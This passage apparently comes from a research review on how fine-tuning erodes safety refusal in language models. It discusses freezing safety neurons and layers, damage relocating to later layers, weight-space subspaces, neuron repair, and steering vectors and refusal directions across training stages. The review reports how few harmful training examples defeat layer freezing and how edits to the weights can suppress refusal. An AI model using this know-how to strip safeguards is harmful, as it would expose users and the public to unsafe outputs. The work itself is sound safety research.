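Wei and colleagues consider freezing effective only when the model is fine-tuned on 10 examples and more than half of its weights are frozen. Even then, the benefit may have little to do with safety neurons, because a model with two thirds of its weights frozen can't change as much. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would have tested this.

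They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. These pathways would lead to compliance, and the change is an override if the old mechanism is still intact. It would not be relocation, because the model has stopped refusing.

Suppose a model gives refusing a score of 4 and complying a score of 1, so it refuses. Fine-tuning raises the score for complying to 6 and leaves the score for refusing at 4. The model now complies, and freezing everything that produces the refusal score would not have prevented this. To test whether fine-tuning overrides refusal in this way, researchers need to measure the two scores separately.

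### What 100 harmless examples change

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, made these measurements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested the released models and versions with extra safety training, fine-tuning all the weights on Alpaca. These are the shares of harmful requests that got unsafe answers:

| Model | Extra safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
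|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

Earlier work attributed the loss of refusal during fine-tuning to a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the least conflict, and more than half of harmful requests still got unsafe answers. Conflicting examples can make the loss of refusal worse, but they aren't necessary for it.

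Other abilities also suffered, but less than refusal did. Accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in a Llama model trained on them, and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. The released Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of nearly a third of its accuracy above guessing.

To track the refusal signal, the researchers converted the residual stream after each layer into word scores and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. In the safety-trained model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, as expected if fine-tuning overrides refusal.

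### Fisher sharpness and the last layer

Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusal is to small changes in each block of weights. For each harmful request $i$, they took the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights in the block. Fisher sharpness is the average squared slope in the most sensitive direction $v$:

$$\text{Sharpness} = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i\cdot v)^2$$

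If sharpness becomes 11.2 times as large, a small step of the same size in the most sensitive direction typically changes the log-probability of refusing about 3.3 times as much, since $\sqrt{11.2}\approx 3.3$.

Safety training had lowered this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's output projection, the MLP matrix that writes into the residual stream. Sharpness for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route near the output and that fine-tuning disrupts this route.

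The collapse may have caused some of the increase, though, because gradients are larger for answers to which a model assigns low probability. If the probability of a refusal's first word falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the square of the gradient on that word's score grows 25-fold. This effect can't easily explain the whole pattern, because a larger error at the output would tend to raise sharpness in every layer.

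The researchers then patched the residual stream from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the first position of the answer. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance, and the reverse patch made the safety-trained model favor compliance. But after the last layer, a model only rescales the residual stream and converts it into word scores, so patching the whole stream there nearly replaces the output. The 96.9% figure would therefore be high wherever fine-tuning had damaged the model.

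The weaker results from earlier layers are more informative. Supplying a healthy activation in those layers didn't fully restore refusal, which suggests that later computation favored compliance. But the later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at every other token, so the experiment doesn't establish that the last layer is the cause.

### Why a few safety examples restore refusal

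Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. If fine-tuning had erased refusal, the ten examples would have had to teach the model which of many different requests to refuse. Training has less to change if the model can still refuse but compliance outweighs refusal. In the earlier example, it could restore refusal by lowering the score for complying from 6 to below 4, without changing the refusal mechanism.

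Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers, without changing any weights. The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained with 10,000. This is weaker evidence, because "I'm sorry" makes a refusal a natural continuation even for a model with little safety training.

Like the ABS-Align study, Guo and colleagues' study lacks a control. They didn't give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training to see whether it would learn to refuse as quickly. They also didn't check whether the recovered models refused too many harmless requests. Together, the recovery and the surviving refusal signal still favor the explanation that fine-tuning overrode refusal, and neither suggests that refusal had moved.

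*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead attributes the loss of refusal to drift and distortion in the refusal representations, and reports that stabilizing them during fine-tuning preserves safety. A weaker refusal signal and a stronger competing signal could both contribute.

### When layers are frozen, the damage moves

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of alternative pathways more directly. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models on small numbers of harmful examples. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the original model's entire residual stream at every token into the fine-tuned model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying it at layer 15 restored most refusals, so the later layers could still produce refusals when given the original model's activations.

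The researchers froze every layer up to and slightly beyond that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, the model refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 5% without freezing. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere kept refusal at only 16% to 24%, so the location mattered. With 100 examples, refusal fell to nearly zero in all six models despite the freeze. In Llama, copying the original activations now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28.

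When the earlier layers were frozen, the damage moved to the later ones. Training changed them until they no longer produced a refusal, even though the input they received was intact. This supports Wei and colleagues' suggestion, at least for harmful data, and protecting the correct location may therefore not be enough to preserve a behavior.

Freezing still reduced harm in ways the refusal rate doesn't measure. A separate classifier rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe without freezing, but 23% to 63% with it. Many of the answers it didn't rate unsafe were neither refusals nor useful help. Some repeated the request and then called it illegal.

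These results also complicate the claim that fine-tuning leaves safety knowledge intact. A probe trained on the original model could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after the fine-tuning damage. But probes did almost as well on base models without safety training, so recognizing harmful requests isn't evidence that a refusal mechanism survived.

### No separate region for safety

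Another approach protects directions in weight space instead of neurons. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether any such directions are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They found the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the models on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

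Compared with random directions, these made the math training more useful and the harmful training more harmful. In a second experiment, the training data was 80% math and 20% harmful answers. Removing the same directions from the weight change lowered math performance as well as harmfulness, so it did not selectively reduce harm. The main directions of the weight change from harmful training also overlapped more with those from math training than with those from the original alignment.

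A rule that blocks changes in this supposed safety region would therefore block much useful learning. This doesn't contradict the finding that a few weights are especially important for refusal. Deleting weights shows which weights refusal currently depends on, whereas the subspace experiments show which directions training uses to change behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues also looked mainly at the strongest directions, so they could have missed a small region specific to safety.

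In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) report that choosing better directions to freeze does help. Suppose refusal depends on $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$. If we freeze only $w_2$, training can still change this sum by changing $w_1$. If we reparameterize the weights so that the sum is a coordinate, we can freeze it to protect refusal, and training can still change another combination of the two weights.

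The WSR-Tune method rotates each chosen weight matrix so that its coordinates follow the main directions of activations on harmful requests and refusals, then freezes the coordinates that matter most for safety. Tests on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B used direct harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, these requests succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered this rate to 34.0%, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4%. Freezing only 10% after the rotation lowered it to 14.7%.

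### When freezing helps

Li and Kim also report a benefit from freezing. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. Their smaller freeze covered the units that matter only for safety and the most important of those with a shared role, about 7.5% of all units. Their larger one covered every unit in both groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave answers to harmful requests the worst rating for harmfulness:

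| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No freeze | Smaller freeze | Larger freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

The protected models were trained for twice as many epochs as the unprotected ones, so they fit the new data at least as well. Slower learning therefore doesn't explain the benefit.

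Li and Kim's results appear to conflict with Wei and colleagues' largely because fine-tuning damaged refusal much less in Li and Kim's model. Both teams tested Llama-2-7B-chat after training on Alpaca, using requests from the same collection and checking answers for refusal phrases. Without freezing, Li and Kim's model complied with 5.3% of the requests, while Wei and colleagues' model complied with 94% after training on 100 examples. Freezing seems to help when refusal is only slightly damaged. The larger freeze in Llama-2 also covered about 72% of the units, far more than a small set of safety neurons.

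Li and Kim argue that training fewer parameters isn't enough to protect refusal, because LoRA left their model less safe than full fine-tuning did. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA was safer. After training on 100 harmless examples, the released Llama model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning, though the LoRA figure rose to 44.8% after 5,000 examples. Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning depend heavily on the training setup, so they can't replace a control that freezes random neurons.

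Lee and colleagues found that freezing the located layers preserved refusal on 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5 of the 100 training examples were harmful, but on only 8% to 14% when 15 were. Freezing could therefore help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it could not stop someone who can choose how many to include.

### Repairing neurons afterwards

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, leave fine-tuning alone and repair the model afterwards:

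1. Build an extra-safe reference model by exaggerating the change that safety training made. If a weight rose from 1.0 to 1.2, their setting extends the rise by another 90%, to 1.38.
2. Find the safety neurons in the reference model.
3. Compare these neurons with those in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer.
4. Copy the reference neurons into layers where they differ most.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. On average, the repair lowered the share of harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8% without reducing accuracy on the task. In the version with 5% harmful data, copying random neurons lowered it from 56.6% to 46.1%, while copying the chosen ones lowered it to 20.4%. The locations therefore still mattered after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had not stopped using those neurons.

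But much of the benefit comes from exaggerating the safety training. In a test on news classification, harmful answers fell from 55.7% to 44.4% when the researchers used neurons from the ordinary safety-trained model, and to 29.9% with the exaggerated ones. The repair seems to work partly by making refusal stronger than it was originally, which could outweigh a remaining tendency to comply.

*NLSR* also reports an overlap above 0.6 between the sets of safety neurons found by three different methods. Each method selected about 30% of the neurons, so random sets would have overlapped by about 0.3 on this measure. The agreement makes it less likely that the locations depend on one scoring method, but it doesn't show how many neurons kept their role during fine-tuning or whether refusal moved.

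*NeST* (2026) trains only selected safety neurons and stores the list so that developers can strengthen refusal in later versions of the same base model. Such a list can go out of date. In the *SafeEvo* experiments on Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.60 between the base model's refusal circuit and the circuits after several steps of safety training. Many different circuits could satisfy their searches, so not all of this difference is movement. Developers could check an old list by ablating its neurons in the new version. Yi and colleagues did not fine-tune their repaired models again, so it is unknown whether a repair survives the next round of training.

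## Do steering vectors and refusal directions still work after the model is trained further?

Steering uses a direction in activation space rather than a list of neurons, so it can keep working when some neurons change. But further training can rotate the direction or change which layer is best for steering, and a vector computed before that training may then have less effect than its developer expects.

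### Computing a steering vector

Researchers compute a steering vector in the same way as a refusal direction. For sycophancy, they average the activations $h$ at one layer over a set of sycophantic answers and a set of non-sycophantic ones, then take the difference:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{sycophantic}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{not sycophantic})$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their language and topics, cancels out. As the model generates text, the researchers then add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at that layer:

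$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so.

A steering vector is specific to a particular layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained vectors by reinforcement learning to improve math performance, instead of computing them from averages. When they added a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the resulting shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers. Accuracy could also depend heavily on the choice of layer, averaging 35.5% on six math tests with a vector at layer 22 but only about 21% with one at layer 23 or 24.

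### What rotation does to an old vector

In the earlier example, training rotated a direction from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.6. A push of 10 along the old direction now has a component of only 6 along the new one. The other component, of size 8, is at right angles to the new direction and may affect something else or nothing.

Methods that remove a direction completely lose more of their effect when the direction moves than methods that add a fixed vector. An activation with a strength of 10 along the new direction is (6, 8). Removing the old direction leaves (0, 8), which still has a strength of 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 along the new one. This removes only 36% of the signal, the square of the cosine between the two directions (0.6).

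| Cosine between old and new directions | Share of the push that adding the old vector supplies | Share of the signal that removing the old direction takes away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.72 | 72% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% |

Making the vector larger restores the push but also increases the side effects. At a cosine of 0.6, getting the full push of 10 requires a vector of length 16.7, which also pushes 13.3 in a perpendicular direction. Some models lose accuracy with little extra steering, even along an up-to-date direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B toward refusal, and its accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10.

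The cosine between the old and new vectors can't by itself show whether the old one still works, because two directions at right angles can sometimes produce the same behavior. Researchers also need to add the old vector to the new model and measure the effect.

### Reusing vectors within a model family

Sinii and colleagues did this with base models, their instruct versions and versions specialized for math. They trained a set of vectors for each model, one per layer, and swapped the sets between models of the same size. They scored each swap by comparing it with the recipient's own vectors:

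$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with borrowed vectors} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with own vectors} - \text{accuracy with none}}$$

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, and a negative gain means they make the model worse.

| Vectors from | Added to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
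| Base | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | |
| Math | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | |

The first two rows are most relevant to a developer who makes a vector and then trains the model further. The base model's vectors kept more than half their effect in the instruct models but only about a third in the math models. A high gain can still mean few extra correct answers if the recipient model's own vectors add little.

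Vectors transferred better from base to instruct models than the other way around. Refusal directions show the opposite pattern, and a base model's refusal direction has almost no effect in its instruct version. One likely reason is that base models can already do some math but rarely refuse.

Some of the transfer between related models may come from simple effects on wording rather than a shared mechanism for reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the improvement.

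In a smaller test, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) used a single vector that makes reasoning models spend less time rechecking their work. They computed it from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and applied it at layer 20 of that model and two others with the same architecture. Accuracy on 500 math problems rose from 60.8% to 78.4% in the original model, and from 66.2% to 81.6% and 72.6% to 81.2% in the other two.

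They didn't compute new vectors for the other two models, so it is unclear how much better those would have worked than the old one. The models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, and steering shortened their answers by about a quarter to a third, so part of the improvement may come from more answers finishing within the limit.

The quality of the original vector mattered too. An earlier method uses keywords such as "wait" to find moments of rechecking. When Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model from just before 541 such moments, it did not reliably recheck again at 93% of them. A vector built from all 541 raised accuracy in the other two models by 10.4 and 2.6 points, compared with 15.4 and 8.6 for one built from only the reliable moments. So a vector can transfer poorly because it was noisy from the start, even if training has not rotated the direction.

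### Refusal directions after different kinds of training

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods, starting from the base model each time, and compared the refusal directions each method produced. The methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

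In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. Directions computed from different samples of prompts usually had cosines above 0.9, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. If the simple rotation model holds, either vector would supply about 72% of the intended push in the other model, but the researchers did not test this by swapping the vectors.

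ORPO used a different mix of data from the other two methods, which could explain some of its difference from ordinary fine-tuning. The data mix can't easily explain why training with reasoning also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, because the two used the same prompts.

The layers where steering worked also differed between the two versions. To make Gemma refuse more, Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction at the five layers where it was strongest relative to the other activations. After training with reasoning, these were layers 22 to 26, and steering there cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 36.0% to 17.2%. After ordinary fine-tuning, they were layers 27 to 31, and the rate fell from 43.2% to 35.2%. Steering at the layers with the largest patching effects worked less well in both versions. As with causal tracing and fact editing, the layer where patching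 has the most effect isn't necessarily the best place to intervene.

These models were trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them doesn't show how much a direction changes from one training stage to the next. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that in OLMo 2 1B, the refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and later stages were closely aligned with the final model's. Refusal directions may therefore change most when a model first learns to refuse.

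### Drift during adversarial training

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) used Mistral-7B to test whether the distance a model's refusal direction has drifted indicates how robust its refusals still are. They trained one copy with R2D2, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while an automated attack keeps updating those requests to get past its refusals. They trained another copy on ordinary conversations for the same number of steps. Then they tested both copies with one fixed set of attacks and with safe prompts that sound dangerous.

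| Step | Attacks that succeed: R2D2 | Attacks that succeed: ordinary training | Safe prompts refused: R2D2 | Safe prompts refused: ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50.5% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 57.0% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 7.6% |

Lan and colleagues measured drift by finding the three main directions that separate harmful from safe prompts at an early checkpoint and again at step 500, then calculating the largest angle between the spaces that the two sets span. The angle was 42.55° for R2D2 and 53.31° for ordinary training. The ordinarily trained model drifted more but was less robust, so more drift doesn't mean more robust refusal.

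This comparison covers only two training runs, each with its own starting checkpoint. The difference in robustness at step 500 also depends on the fixed attacks. When the researchers generated new attacks against the R2D2 model, 61.3% succeeded, but they didn't repeat this test on the other model. Still, the R2D2 run alone shows that a small amount of drift doesn't guarantee robust refusal.

Lan and colleagues track what they call the best admissible carrier. At each checkpoint, they compute candidate refusal directions at many layers and at the last five token positions of the prompt. They discard any candidate whose removal changes the model's output on safe prompts by more than a set amount, then choose the remaining one that scores best at controlling refusal. Under R2D2, the best carrier was at layer 23 or 24 through step 100 and at layer 0 from step 250. Under ordinary training, it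 had already moved to an early layer by step 50.

The paper calls this relocation, but it doesn't meet the definition used here. A late-layer direction can be ruled out because removing it has begun to affect safe prompts, even if it still influences refusal. The layer-0 direction also controlled refusal much less strongly, with the refusal part of its score falling from about 0.97 to about 0.20. When the researchers removed it at step 500, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time instead of 25.0%. When they removed the three main directions at that layer, the model refused 96.8% of safe prompts, so it doesn't need the layer-0 direction to refuse. The change does show that the best layer for an intervention can shift within a few hundred steps.

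### Keeping a vector on during training

Preventive steering adds a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with the vector added, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction itself to fit the data.

Suppose a model starts with a sycophancy level of 1 and the training data reflects a level of 5. If the vector adds 4 during training, there is no error left to correct, and the model returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector adds only 2, training changes the weights to add the other 2, and the model ends up at 3 after the vector is removed. Training can also change the weights along other directions to fit anything in the data that the vector doesn't capture.

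*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this mechanism. Its vectors point from the activations for a model's own answers to those for the reference answers in the training data. Ordinary training moved the activations partly in that direction, but training with a vector added moved them almost at right angles to it (cosine −0.05), so the weights had not learned the shift that the vector supplied. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on grade-school math was 64.1% after training with vectors, compared with 59.1% after ordinary training. Adding a vector again at test time lowered the accuracy of the model trained with vectors.

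Preventing an unwanted trait has worked less well. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results of fine-tuning with the strongest vector they tried, measured after they removed the vector.

| Model | Trait | Trait level after preventive steering | Successful attacks after ordinary fine-tuning | Successful attacks after preventive steering |
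|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the trait remained in five of the six cases. The vector may have been too weak, or the models may have learned the trait along another direction. Tang and colleagues didn't test which. Researchers could find out by subtracting the persona vector from the finished model's activations. If the trait disappears, the model learned it along the original direction; otherwise, the model probably learned it along another one.

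The hallucination vector also affected refusal far more than it affected hallucination. Training on hallucinated answers had weakened refusal, and the vector seems to have prevented much of that, which was a helpful side effect in this case. Each result comes from a single training run.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction during training instead of adding one. The developer finds a direction for an unwanted concept, projects it out of the activations at chosen layers while the model trains, and stops projecting once training ends. At those layers, the weights can't learn to use the direction, because the activations have no component along it and no gradient passes through it. The developer doesn't have to guess how strong a vector to use. But whatever the model already had along that direction returns when the projection stops. The model can also learn to represent the concept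 along a different direction, or to write it back into the residual stream after the last projected layer. To check for this, researchers could recompute the concept's direction in the finished model and test whether the behavior depends on the old direction or the new one.

### When the effect becomes part of the weights

A model can also learn a steering vector's effect from data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student model trains only on number sequences generated by another model that is being steered. No vector is added to the student, but within 1,000 steps its activations shift in much the same direction as the vector, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait tested. Preventive steering instead adds the vector to the student during training, so the student's weights don't need to reproduce the effect.

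Developers can also write steering directly into a model's weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this to five instruct models, either to suppress refusal or to shorten answers, and then trained them further. Supervised fine-tuning used general instructions and answers, and about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback used different data, so differences between the last two columns can't be attributed to the training method alone.

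| Average over five models | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Refusal largely returned after supervised fine-tuning, although training had undone at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights. The presence of an edit is therefore weak evidence that it still works. Results also varied by model, with answers staying short in all three Llama models but returning to their original length in SOLAR-10.7B.

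Glass and colleagues suggest that the models bypassed the edit and that refusal may no longer depend on the original direction, but they didn't test this. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, so the models might instead have learned to produce the same direction from different inputs. Recomputing the refusal direction after fine-tuning and comparing it with the original would help distinguish these explanations.

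### Recompute the vector or search for a new layer?

Developers can recompute a vector after every training stage, since this only requires running the new model on the original sets of examples. Recomputing is enough if the new vector, added at the old layer, changes the behavior as much as the old vector did before training, without more side effects. Recomputing is most likely to be enough when the model already had the behavior and the later training had a similar objective.

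If the recomputed vector has a weaker effect, the developer should test other layers. The evidence from Gemma and Mistral suggests testing them after a change of training objective or after adversarial training, even if the old layer still seems to work. A different model family also needs its own search for a good layer. Chen and colleagues used layer 15 in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. That layer worked well in Qwen, but Llama did better with layer 10 or 19. They could find a good layer for each model with a quarter of an epoch of training per candidate and 500 held-out training examples.

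Sometimes later layers stop responding to the signal, so a new vector at the old layer can't help. This happened when researchers froze a model's earlier layers and fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The developer then has to intervene after the layers that changed, or retrain those layers.
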